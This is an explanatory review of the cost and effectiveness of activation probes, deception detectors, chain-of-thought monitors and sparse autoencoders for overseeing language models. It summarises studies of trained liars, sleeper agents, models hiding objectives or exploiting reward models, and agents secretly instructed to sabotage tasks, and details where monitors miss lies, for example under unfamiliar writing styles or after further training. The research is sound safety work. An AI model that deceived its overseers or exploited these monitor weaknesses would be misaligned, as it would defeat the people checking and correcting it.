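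Measurements of probes that run beside the model are more encouraging. In *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), probes with 12.6 million parameters ran in under 1 millisecond on an 8-billion-parameter model, while generating an answer typically took 50 to 500 milliseconds. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that its probe took 0.35 to 0.69 milliseconds across six open models, including the time to extract the activations. That probe decides whether a model should use a tool, but a linear safety probe would do the same kind of calculation.

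The largest of those six probes has 11 times as many inputs as the smallest but takes less than twice as long, so much of the delay is probably overhead that does not depend on the probe's size. The probe for Llama-3.1-8B takes 0.35 milliseconds, only about 90 times faster than the 31.9 milliseconds the audit measured for Llama Guard 3, a model of the same size. The two measurements come from different studies and probably different machines, but the gap in time is clearly much smaller than the millionfold gap in operations.

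The tool-use probe also runs only once, after the model has read the prompt. A monitor that checks every generated token would have to run the probe each time. Yu and colleagues measured about 7 milliseconds per token for Llama-3.1-8B without monitoring, so an extra 0.35 milliseconds per token would add about 5%. Better software could reduce the added time by combining the probe with the model's other operations.

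Probes have a clearer advantage in memory. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone of a 7-billion-parameter guard model take up 14 gigabytes, compared with 0.07 gigabytes for Meyoyan and Del Corro's 35-million-parameter probe. For a small operator, not having to buy or rent another accelerator may be worth more than the reduced computation.

### The saving belongs to whoever runs the model

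A business that hosts an open model can access the model's activations and can adapt its probe with little data. After fine-tuning the monitored models, Sadhu and colleagues refitted their probe with ten pairs of examples, and its AUROC stayed within 0.007 of the original.

Like an outside auditor, a business that buys answers from a closed model would have to run an open model just to obtain activations. To use McKenzie and colleagues' probe, it would have to run nearly two-fifths of Llama-3.3-70B, up to the layer the probe reads. This takes about 54 billion operations per token, more than three times as many as their fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B classifier uses, and that classifier also did slightly better on the test sets.

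## Deception probes: promising detection, no measured saving yet

A misuse probe looks for something a careful reader could usually find in the text, such as a request for help with a pathogen, but deception may leave no trace there. A model's denial that it has a hidden goal, for example, can read the same whether the model is lying or telling the truth. Activations should be especially useful here, because a separate classifier can't find evidence that isn't in the text. But the lack of evidence in the text also makes it hard to tell whether a probe works.

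### What counts as a lie?

An expert can tell whether a prompt asks for an exploit by reading it, but to label an answer as deceptive, researchers also need to know what the model believed when it answered. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can label with confidence. They define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve something, and many of the examples in use may be something simpler. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice has probably learned a reflex, and a model in a fictional scenario may only be playing a part. A prompt may also change what the model believes, in which case its false answer is sincere.

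Many researchers therefore try to detect lies, meaning statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its intent. This still requires evidence of what the model believes. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) accepts three kinds: the conversation contains the fact that the model contradicts, the model reliably gives the true answer once the pressure to lie is gone, or the model's training required it to learn the fact. The paper's training data relies mainly on facts in the conversation and well-known facts, because labels based on these don't depend on which model is speaking.

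### An early success and its threshold

Much of this work follows the approach of Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (February 2025). They trained a linear probe on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B under contrasting instructions, some calling for honesty and some for deception. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) use the same method in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. In their example, the user asks for either "factual and accurate" or "false and inaccurate" information, and the reply in both cases is that the blue whale is the world's largest mammal. Because the replies are identical, the probe can only learn how the instruction changes the activations.

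The original probe had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 on test scenarios in which the model deceived someone, such as roleplays, according to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026). With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies, it reportedly detected at least 96% of deceptive replies.

The 96% depended on how the threshold was calculated. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, could reproduce the figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The probe scores a reply by averaging over its tokens, but the code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, pooled across all replies. Long replies dominate that pool, so it is a poor guide to how many replies will exceed the threshold. Correcting this reduced detection on the roleplaying test from 96% to 73.2%. The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it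 could not have revealed the problem. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had noted that small changes, such as using a different layer, could greatly alter the share of lies caught.

The training instructions matter even more than the layer. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 probes and attributes 70.6% of the variation in their performance to the system prompt, the standing instruction given to the model before a conversation. Choosing the best probe for each kind of deception raised the AUROC by 0.108, compared with 0.032 for the best single probe across all kinds, but the researchers chose the probes for each kind after seeing the results.

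Even a perfect score on held-out examples may not show what a probe has learned. If every training instruction calls for the true answer, "true" and "what the model was told to say" have the same labels, and the probe could have learned either. *The Truth Was Never Gone* describes two probes that scored perfectly on held-out examples. On trials designed to separate the two possibilities, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

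### Do artificially trained liars lie?

Anthropic had tried probes on a different kind of deception in 2024, in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*. Sleeper agents are models that researchers have trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears, such as a particular phrase. The probes could detect when such a model was about to misbehave. But Smith and colleagues question whether these models deceive strategically. They think Anthropic's own probe results suggest a conditioned reflex instead. If so, success on sleeper agents is weak evidence that a probe would catch a model that had learned to scheme without being trained to misbehave.

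Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of model organisms (models trained to have an undesirable trait) and found little evidence that most of them believed what they supposedly concealed. In one family, a model trained to treat every user as female still assumed the user was male in 23% of test cases.

The team then trained 13 model organisms of its own, based on two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. The model organisms write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. One reasons that the user is a woman and uses feminine forms when translating into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers kept only answers for which the reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief.

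They compared four detectors on these models and on ordinary models prompted to lie. The scores below are balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Detector | Prompted lying | Trained lying |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe, based on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe, which uses activations from the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
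| Classifier using the model's yes/no probabilities on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, reading the answer and the chain of thought | 0.95–0.97 | 0.82 |

The Apollo probe's AUROC on trained lying was still 0.75, meaning it scored a random lie above a random honest answer about 75% of the time. But a threshold set on ordinary chat no longer separated the two. This is a serious weakness in a monitor, because its operator has to choose a threshold before knowing which answers are lies.

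GPT-5.5 Pro's lead is partly due to the study's design, since the researchers had selected lies that showed up in the chain of thought. It did much worse on prompted lies by four older models that don't write out their reasoning, scoring 0.52 to 0.60. The Apollo probe scored 0.74 to 0.84 on those. A probe might therefore be worth having where the reasoning is missing or unreliable, even if a language model does better when the reasoning is available.

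### What the benchmarks found

*Liars' Bench*, published by Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues in 2025, covers both prompted and trained lying. According to Cooney and colleagues, the Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier performed close to chance in many of the benchmark's settings. But some of the labels are doubtful. One setting counts a wrong answer to a question about dangerous knowledge as a lie if the model gets the question right when it is phrased harmlessly. An automated check of the Llama-3.3-70B examples in that setting disagreed with 34% of the "lying" labels and 13% of the "honest" ones.

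Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found a similar problem in a new dataset. In 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model had been told to lie but gave the correct answer anyway. The probes scored these about as high as successful lies. The probes may have detected an intention to deceive, or just the instruction to deceive, which an operator could find in the prompt without a probe.

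Kumar's probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data, but did no better than chance on the largest model when it wrote in unfamiliar styles, such as a pirate's or a poet's. Training on four styles restored the average AUROC to 0.983 on four other styles. A probe trained on simple factual lies had an AUROC of 0.147 on a different deception benchmark, which means it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones.

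Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2025) tested whether activations add anything to the text by giving a language-model monitor the probe's scores and measuring how much the monitor improved. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the gain as weak, and as negative on the one dataset where the text alone settled whether the answer was true. Kumar also describes the advantage as modest. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite the same work more favourably, as showing that probes match or beat text monitors on many tasks.

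Politically censored models let researchers test probes without artificially training a model to deceive. Casademunt and colleagues asked two Qwen models 90 questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, about which the models often give false answers but sometimes reveal knowledge of the facts. Probes detected many of the falsehoods. Asking the model to judge its own answer, presented as another model's, worked better than probes on the larger model and about equally well on the smaller one. The researchers call probes cheaper, because a model asked to judge often has to write a long response, but they don't give a price.

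*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of agents that use tools under pressure, shows that a high AUROC can be misleading. It reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a linear probe that detects falsification by Gemini agents, but the probe caught only 18.9% of cases at a 1% false positive rate and 56.8% at 2%. Like other outsiders, the researchers had to run a second model, GLM-4.7-Flash, to obtain activations.

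### A stronger probe for agents

The best results so far come from Hollinsworth and colleagues at FAR.AI, a research organisation. They trained probes on 152,980 conversations and tested them on agents doing ordinary computer tasks. In some runs, they secretly instructed the agent to carry out a harmful side task. After every action, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and measured the difference between the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

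The probes were tested on two collections of such tasks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. On SHADE-Arena, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best language model that read only the agent's actions. On BashArena, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%. The difference was larger when the threshold was set to flag only 1% of harmless steps. The best probe on a large Qwen model then had a detection rate for steps after sabotage began that was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than that of a monitor based on Kimi K3, a large open model.

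These text monitors didn't see the chain of thought. The researchers left it out because future models may not reason in readable text, but they acknowledge that the most powerful text monitors use it, so the experiment doesn't show that a probe could replace such a monitor and give comparable protection. The sabotage also came from explicit instructions, and the researchers set the thresholds on the test data. Even with a 1% false positive rate, an agent that took 100 steps would trigger about one false alarm per run. Hollinsworth and colleagues expect false positives to be a challenge in real deployments.

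Their probes also worked on several of the AI Security Institute's model organisms, with AUROCs above 90% on five of the eight hidden-goal models tested, one of which FAR.AI had trained itself. But a much simpler method, comparing the probabilities that the model assigned to admitting and denying a lie, did about as well, with a median AUROC of 91.3% against 90.8% for the probe. For those models, asking about the lie accounted for much of the probe's accuracy, and reading the activations added little.

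The paper describes text monitors as orders of magnitude more expensive than the probes, but its main text doesn't include a measured price. The probe certainly needs little computation. The larger of the two designs the researchers recommend has about 7.3 million parameters on the large Qwen model. Applying all of those parameters at each of the six layers the probe uses would take roughly 0.3% of the computation the model needs for the same tokens.

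The added question may take more compute than the probe. With the Qwen and Nemotron models in the study, adding the question removes the agent's earlier reasoning from the conversation by default. The activations computed while the agent was working depended on that reasoning, so an operator using this set-up would have to run the remaining text through the model again. Keeping the reasoning, as the researchers did with Kimi K3, would avoid most of this extra computation.

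### Training transcripts instead of live traffic

Developers have begun to look for signs of deception in activations, but the clearest example comes from training. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on monitoring activations at scale on reinforcement-learning transcripts, which record a model's attempts at training tasks. *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of that part of the card, describes a system that sampled these transcripts and flagged those with unusually strong activity in features linked to deception, cheating on tasks and distress. The system then grouped the flagged transcripts and filtered them for worrying behaviour.

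The features came from a sparse autoencoder, so this method was not a deception probe of the kind tested above. It also didn't screen users' conversations. It may have saved researchers from reading many transcripts, but the summary doesn't compare its cost with that of another method.

### The price of reading the chain of thought

A deception probe would most obviously replace a second language model that reads the first one's reasoning. Reading the reasoning can be far more effective than checking actions and outputs alone, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). The second model can be weaker than the first, as in OpenAI's earlier *CoT Monitoring*, where GPT-4o successfully monitored the more capable o3-mini for cheating on programming tasks.

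The cost of such a monitor depends heavily on how often it reads and how much it writes. In simplified form, it is

cost = (tokens read × input price) + (tokens written × output price)

Suppose an agent's run contains 20 messages of 500 tokens each. A monitor that reads each message once processes 10,000 tokens. A monitor that rereads the whole run so far after each new message processes 105,000, unless it stores its earlier computations. If the monitor reasons before giving its verdict, it writes 10 to 100 times as much, according to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026). An operator could save a good deal of computation without a probe by checking less often or asking for shorter verdicts.

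Few measurements exist of the computing time that monitoring takes. *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports one from a laboratory test on models with hidden triggers. The guarded model took an average of 4.91 seconds to generate a response. The researchers timed two language-model monitors and their own detector, InertiaGuard, which adds short cues to the reasoning and uses the guarded model's own output probabilities. The last column is the time multiplied by the number of accelerators, assuming that the guarded model runs on one.

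| Monitor | Extra accelerators | Added time | Added accelerator time, relative to generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, which reasons before judging | 2 | 1.42 s | 58% |
| GLM-4.5V | 4 | 0.14 s | 11% |
| InertiaGuard | 0 | 0.81 s | 16% |

Reserving two accelerators for gpt-oss-120b would triple the hardware for each guarded model, but sharing them among many guarded models would add only about 58%. With sharing, GLM-4.5V would add less hardware than InertiaGuard, although InertiaGuard needs no second model. The comparison is rough because the two monitors ran on faster serving software than the guarded model and InertiaGuard, and the test handled one request at a time.

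On these figures, a deception probe that cost nothing to run and escalated 5% of responses to gpt-oss-120b would cut the added cost from 58% to 2.9%, a 20-fold reduction. This estimate assumes that the probe catches nearly everything the monitor would have caught, but the *AgentDecept* probe missed 43% of falsifications when it flagged 2% of ordinary turns.

A probe may also need regular retraining. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites a study in which further reinforcement learning reduced the average AUROC of deception probes to 0.376 on unfamiliar data, although the training had not targeted the probes.

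None of this amounts to a measured saving. These are laboratory studies, and no developer appears to have published the cost of monitoring the same live traffic for deception before and after adding a probe. Some developers may have no existing monitoring cost to reduce. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that cost was one reason developers hadn't applied powerful text monitors to the agents involved in recent security incidents. For those developers, a probe would be a new expense, though perhaps a small one for the protection it adds.

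OpenAI may be well placed to make the comparison. By March 2026, it was using GPT-5.4 Thinking to monitor the actions and reasoning of its internal coding agents, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Coding Agents Monitoring System Tracks Chain-of-Thought for Misalignment* (2026). It could test the activation classifiers it described for agents in August on the same work and record the cost and missed cases for both methods.

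## Circuits and sparse autoencoders: what the research cost and what it returned

The probes described so far don't require an explanation of how a model works, but many interpretability researchers want one that a person can understand. Looking for one takes far more computing than probes do, and the value of the results is harder to estimate in money.

### From pictures of neurons to circuits

The research began with networks that classify images. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert generated pictures that made a chosen neuron respond as strongly as possible, which gave a first idea of what the neuron detected. But knowing what a neuron detects doesn't explain how the network computes it, so Olah and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, turned to the connections between neurons. They made three claims:

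- Networks contain meaningful features, such as a detector for curves or for wheels.
- Interpretable circuits connect these features. A car detector, for example, combines detectors for wheels and windows.
- Similar features and circuits appear in different networks.

The third claim matters for cost because, if it is true, researchers who have explained one model can reuse part of that work on the next.

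Language models proved harder to interpret than image classifiers because few of their neurons correspond to a single clear feature. One neuron may respond to several unrelated things.

### More features than neurons

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offered an explanation, which it called superposition. A network that needs to represent more features than it has neurons can give each feature a direction, meaning a particular combination of neurons, and let the directions overlap.

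A very small case shows how it works. Suppose a layer has two neurons and three features, with directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the activations by that feature's direction and adds up the results, just as a linear probe does. If only A is active, the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C. Replacing negative numbers with zero then removes the errors. If A and B are both active, both readings are 0.5, so the network still identifies them but underestimates their strength. If all three are active, they cancel out and the network loses all the information.

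The arrangement therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning rarely active. If each of three features is independently active in 10% of inputs, two or more are active together in 2.8% of inputs, compared with 50% if each is active half the time.

Elhage and colleagues observed this effect in small networks trained on artificial data. With five features and two dimensions, a network represented only the two most important features when all five were usually active. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network represented all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. The researchers caution that it is unclear how far such results apply to real networks. But larger networks have much more room for superposition, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

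Packing features together harms a network's performance least when the features are rare and unimportant, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning. This could be a problem for safety research, which often looks for rare behaviour.

If superposition is common in language models, studying neurons one at a time won't reveal much, but a direction in activation space can still have a clear meaning. A linear probe finds one such direction, while a sparse autoencoder is trained to find thousands or millions.

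### Training a sparse autoencoder

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, describe an SAE as two steps. The encoder turns a list x of n activations into a list f of M feature values, where M is much larger than n. The decoder tries to rebuild the original activations from those values:

f = σ(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·f + b_dec

W_enc, W_dec, b_enc and b_dec are learned numbers, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. In Gemma Scope, σ sets every feature value below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. It is not the sigmoid used in probes.

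Training minimises the loss

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·‖f‖₀

The first term is the squared difference between the original and rebuilt activations. The second is λ times the number of active features. Suppose an SAE could rebuild some activations with two features and a squared error of 0.5, or with ten features and a squared error of 0.1. At λ = 0.01, the losses are 0.52 and 0.20, so training favours ten features. At λ = 0.1, they are 0.7 and 1.1, so training favours two.

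Earlier SAEs instead penalized the sum of the features' absolute values, according to *Follow the Features* (2026). This also encourages sparsity, but it makes active features look weaker than they are.

Neither loss rewards a feature for being understandable to a person. Researchers hope that sparsity will make features understandable, but this is hard to check. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cites an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features. One type of SAE recovered 98.4% of them when it kept 20 features active per input, but only 23.4% when it kept 50. Researchers can't calculate the equivalent score for a real language model because they don't know its true features.

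Two groups published influential papers on SAEs for language models in 2023. Hoagy Cunningham, who later led work on Anthropic's probes, was the first author of one. In 2024, Anthropic extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model.

SAE features show what a model represents at one point, but not how it computes the next step. To study the computation, researchers train transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but imitate what a component of the model does to its input. In 2025, Anthropic's circuit-tracing work used transcoders to graph how features influence one another. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, the model activated features for Texas before it answered Austin. Replacing them with features for California changed the answer to Sacramento.

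### What the computing cost

Lieberum and colleagues say that SAEs, unlike probes, can be "highly expensive and difficult to train". Their own project, Gemma Scope, is one of the best-documented examples. It covers Google's Gemma 2 models and contains more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features, although many of the features probably overlap. The team released more than 2,000 SAEs, counting versions with different levels of sparsity.

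Gemma Scope used over 20% of the computation that OpenAI needed to train GPT-3. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which required about 3.15 × 10²³ operations by the usual rule of six per parameter per token, so Gemma Scope used at least 6.3 × 10²². A separate classifier the size of Gemma 3 4B could process nearly 8 trillion tokens with that much computation, enough to screen almost 400 million exchanges of the average length in Sharma and colleagues' Claude.ai sample.

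The comparison only gives a sense of scale, because Google DeepMind paid once for Gemma Scope, a research resource that anyone can reuse, while a company that runs a classifier pays for it every day.

Training a single SAE takes less compute. Each was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. An SAE with 131,000 features took 45 milliseconds to train on a batch of 4,096 tokens using eight of Google's older accelerators, so training on 8 billion tokens would take about 24 hours. McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes in up to two hours on one newer accelerator. Neither time includes collecting the activations.

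Storage was also a problem. The activations for 8 billion tokens at one place in Gemma 2 9B took up about 100 tebibytes, and the project stored about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) in total. Lieberum and colleagues still found this cheaper than recomputing the activations for each SAE. Anthropic's probe engineers chose not to store activations, but they could test several small probes on each batch before discarding it.

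Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports storing about 110 petabytes, nearly five times as much as its predecessor, and training more than 1 trillion parameters. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the release covers every layer of ten Gemma 3 models and warns that circuit analysis can become very costly on the larger ones.

An SAE also takes more computation to run than a probe. With 262,000 features on one layer of Gemma 3 27B, the encoder needs about 2.8 billion operations per token, or about 5% of the computation for running the model. A linear probe on the same layer needs about 11,000 operations. An SAE with 16,000 features would add only about 0.3%. The extra computation gives the operator values for thousands of features at once, rather than the single score a probe gives.

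### What the labels cost

The features of a newly trained SAE are numbered but unlabeled. To label a feature, researchers usually show a language model texts that activate the feature and ask for a description. They then need to check whether the description is right.

In July 2024, EleutherAI, a research group that develops open AI tools, estimated the cost of labelling and checking 1.5 million features of GPT-2, a small and old model. It would be about $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods.

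Most of the saving comes from simpler checks. The older method, simulation, asks a language model to predict how strongly a feature responds to every token. Detection only asks which whole passages activate the feature, and fuzzing asks whether someone has marked the right words in a passage. The group's price table makes it possible to estimate the cost of labelling Gemma Scope's 30 million features:

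| Task | GPT-4o mini, per million features | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, per million features | Calculated cost for 30 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing descriptions | $160 | $3,400 | $4,800 to $102,000 |
| Checking by detection or fuzzing | $125 | $2,540 | $3,750 to $76,200 |
| Checking by simulation | $4,700 | $96,000 | $141,000 to $2.9 million |

These are 2024 prices, and cheaper models have appeared since. The 24-fold to 150-fold reduction from $200,000 makes interpretability research cheaper but has no direct effect on the price of a safeguard. The cheaper checks also have weaknesses. EleutherAI found that a significant share of descriptions failed when a language model used them to write new text that should activate the feature.

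Nobody appears to have published a total cost for circuits and SAE research. The computing figures above cover only Google's two open collections. Other groups have trained SAEs on other models, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests two of these collections, Llama Scope and Qwen Scope. Anthropic and OpenAI have trained SAEs on their own closed models. The figures also exclude salaries, which are probably a large part of the total.

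### Auditing models

The result most relevant to safety is the ability to find a problem in a model without knowing what to look for. Anthropic tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. They trained a model to exploit errors in the reward models that developers use to score answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, using methods that included SAEs, attacks on the model's behaviour and searches of its training data. The fourth team, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, failed to find it.

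This is evidence that SAEs can help in an audit, but weaker evidence that they were necessary, because the successful teams also had the training data, and searching text costs little compared with training an SAE. A better test of value for money would give all teams the same budget and data, but give only some of them SAEs.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team are sceptical about SAEs in general but particularly hopeful about this kind of exploratory work. They think SAEs could help researchers investigate mysterious failures, where nobody has the labelled examples that a probe needs.

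Developers have also used SAE features to inspect models before release, as Anthropic did when it searched Claude Mythos Preview's training transcripts. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar idea to groups of AI agents in training. The researchers used an SAE with 262,000 features to tag the agents' transcripts, then looked for features that became more or less common as training went on. Such a search can find changes that nobody thought to test for, but a language model reading the same transcripts could also find them. Neither example shows which method finds more real problems for the same money.

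### Finding faults in datasets

SAEs have also exposed mistakes in data. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues were training classifiers to detect harmful requests, using harmful prompts from one collection and harmless prompts from another. SAE features revealed that the collections differed in formatting, such as whether prompts ended in brackets. A classifier could have used the brackets to tell the collections apart without detecting harm.

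The team corrected the formatting before comparing SAE probes with ordinary linear probes. The linear probes performed better, possibly partly because the team had used SAEs to clean up the training data. But the researchers think they could plausibly have found the formatting problem without SAEs, given more time, and they point to other work in which simpler methods did about as well.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched 10,000 examples from the data used to train Tulu 3, an open language model, for features of prompts that tend to occur with particular features of answers. Answers to mathematical prompts often included the sentence "I hope it is correct". Tests on new prompts showed that Tulu 3 had learned this odd habit and sometimes extended it to programming questions, especially those that had several parts and involved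 a character.

The language model that Jiang and colleagues used for comparison missed this pattern. Counting repeated phrases would probably have exposed the sentence, though it wouldn't have shown which kinds of prompt trigger it. The fault is also harmless. The same method might find a dangerous fault, but this example doesn't show that it can.

### Does a feature explain anything?

Circuits research aims above all at scientific understanding, and the theory of superposition is a good example of its progress. The theory explains why single neurons are often hard to interpret and suggests what to study instead. Experiments on small networks confirm parts of it. It is much less certain whether the features of a particular SAE explain a particular language model.

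Lamsiyah and colleagues separate several questions that researchers often treat as one. A feature may have an accurate description but not be useful for any task, or be useful for a task without playing the part in the model's computation that researchers think it plays.

Even a successful intervention can appear to confirm a false explanation. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample from 2024 in which researchers change a model's answer by editing its activations along one direction that combines two parts. The first part varies with the concept of interest but has no effect on the output, and the second affects the output but is normally inactive. The edit transfers a signal from the first part to the second, so the answer changes through a route that the model doesn't normally use.

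Some of the standard scores have a similar weakness. In several settings, SAEs trained on a network with random parameters scored about as well for interpretability as SAEs trained on a real language model. A random network hasn't learned anything, so a good score doesn't prove that an SAE has found something the model learned.

A cheaper method can also be better at controlling a model. In one test, researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards answering in a chosen language. A direction computed from the difference between average activations, which requires no SAE, scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance. The equivalent method with SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap, but its extra expense had no clear benefit in this case.

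### A saving in text analysis

Jiang and colleagues report that SAEs can find differences between collections of text with two to eight times fewer tokens than language models need. This is a serious counterexample to the claim that SAEs have no cost saving comparable to that of probes.

The researchers pass each text through Llama 3.3 70B and record the strongest response of every SAE feature. This gives an SAE embedding, a list of numbers in which each position has a readable label. To compare two collections of texts, they count how often each feature appears in each collection and select the features that differ most. Gemini 2.5 Flash then improves the labels of the top 200 features and turns them into at most ten hypotheses. In the two alternative methods, Gemini compares the answers to each prompt directly, and the researchers then summarise or cluster the differences it lists.

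| Comparison | SAE method, tokens | Language model with summaries | Language model with clusters | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three leading models, each against nine others | 3.5 million | 25.3 million | 27.5 million | 7.2-fold to 7.9-fold |
| LLaVA-Next against Vicuna-7B | 0.7 million | 1.7 million | 1.3 million | 1.9-fold to 2.4-fold |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without a prompt about evaluation or deployment | 7.4 million | 15.4 million | 13.3 million | 1.8-fold to 2.1-fold |

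Whether using fewer tokens saves money depends on the price of each model's tokens. In the last comparison, Llama processes 6.3 million of the SAE method's 7.4 million tokens, so the saving would disappear if a Llama token cost about twice as much as a Gemini token. In the first comparison, the SAE method would still be cheaper if Llama tokens cost nearly ten times as much. These estimates assume that reading and writing tokens cost the same. Llama only reads, which is normally cheaper, so the actual saving from SAEs may be somewhat larger.

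The largest reduction depends on the SAE method processing each model's answers once and reusing the results in later comparisons, while the alternatives start again each time. But a language model could also describe each answer once, and researchers could reuse those descriptions. Comparing the SAE with that approach would be a fairer test of what the SAE adds. Jiang and colleagues also used a ready-made SAE from Goodfire, an interpretability company, with most of its labels already written. Their token count doesn't include the SAE's training.

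The quality of the results was mixed. The SAE method found larger differences on average than the alternatives, and its hypotheses held up more often when many models were involved. With two models, its hypotheses held up about as often as the alternatives' and together captured as many of the target model's distinctive answers or slightly fewer. In a test of recovering known differences between groups of film descriptions, the method scored 0.75 out of 1, while GPT-5 with a simple prompt scored 0.90. On known differences in tone, the method scored 0.80 and GPT-5 scored 0.78.

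SAEs didn't save computation on every task either. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary embeddings, whose numbers have no readable labels, still need less computation for grouping similar texts and searching through them.

The cost of these studies is partly a safety cost, because it is useful for safety to check whether a model behaves differently when a prompt mentions evaluation, and to search training data for unwanted patterns. If SAEs make such studies cheaper, safety researchers can do more of them. But this saves money on occasional research, whereas Anthropic's probe reduces the cost of checking every conversation. These experiments didn't make any safeguard in use cheaper. The saving is therefore an exception to the claim that SAEs save nothing, but it isn't comparable with the saving from probes.

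### Should savings count at all?

A defender of circuits research could object that this is the wrong standard. In a forum post about *Zoom In*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described Olah's belief that machine learning should be more like the natural sciences and seek understanding first. On this view, a lack of savings after a few years counts against circuits research no more than it would against research in biology. In 2024, Lieberum and colleagues also called SAEs an immature technique, with open problems to solve before they could help prevent deception by AI agents.

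There is also a more specific argument for this research, which is that researchers have few trustworthy examples of deception to train a probe on. If they could understand the model's computation directly, they might detect kinds of deception they had never seen, and no saving on misuse classifiers would replace that ability.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues accept the goal but dispute how long to wait for signs of progress. If SAEs are going to be useful for ambitious tasks, the team argues, they should already make something possible that simpler methods can't do easily. The benefit doesn't have to be a saving, so an audit that succeeded only because of SAEs would count. The team found too few convincing cases and concluded that the field had probably invested too much in SAEs.

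Their argument is stronger against SAEs than against the wider search for understanding. It can't rule out a later breakthrough, and the team says that fundamental flaws are extremely hard to distinguish from fixable ones. But anyone who defends the research on those grounds should say what result would count against it. A reasonable test would be whether the research leads to accurate predictions about a model's behaviour in new situations, since it could pass that test without saving any money.

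Google DeepMind's choices reflect this uncertainty. Its interpretability team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority but still released Gemma Scope 2, hoping other researchers would find it useful.

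## Sparse autoencoders as classifiers: tests at DeepMind and use at Rakuten

Researchers can easily test whether an SAE's features make a better classifier than the raw activations do, whether or not the SAE has found the concepts the language model uses. If probes trained on SAE features did better, SAE research could be credited with some of the saving from probes.

Ordinary probes do better than sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes in most published comparisons. The main exception comes from Rakuten, a Japanese internet company that deployed SAE probes in 2025 to find personal data in messages to its AI agents.

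### Harmful requests in unfamiliar disguises

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind published their comparison in March 2025. They chose to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B because the task mattered outside interpretability and seemed to suit SAEs.

The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, both public collections. The team added jailbreaks to some of the harmful prompts. It also made some harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained, so that a classifier couldn't succeed just by spotting dangerous words. The training set had 4,046 examples. The final test used another 3,850, which came mostly from other collections and used jailbreaks and harmless rewrites that the probes had not seen.

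The team expected SAE probes to perform better under this change. A linear probe has a weight for every activation, so it can fit thousands of accidental differences between the training collections. A probe limited to a few meaningful features is less prone to this error, provided the SAE has learned the right features.

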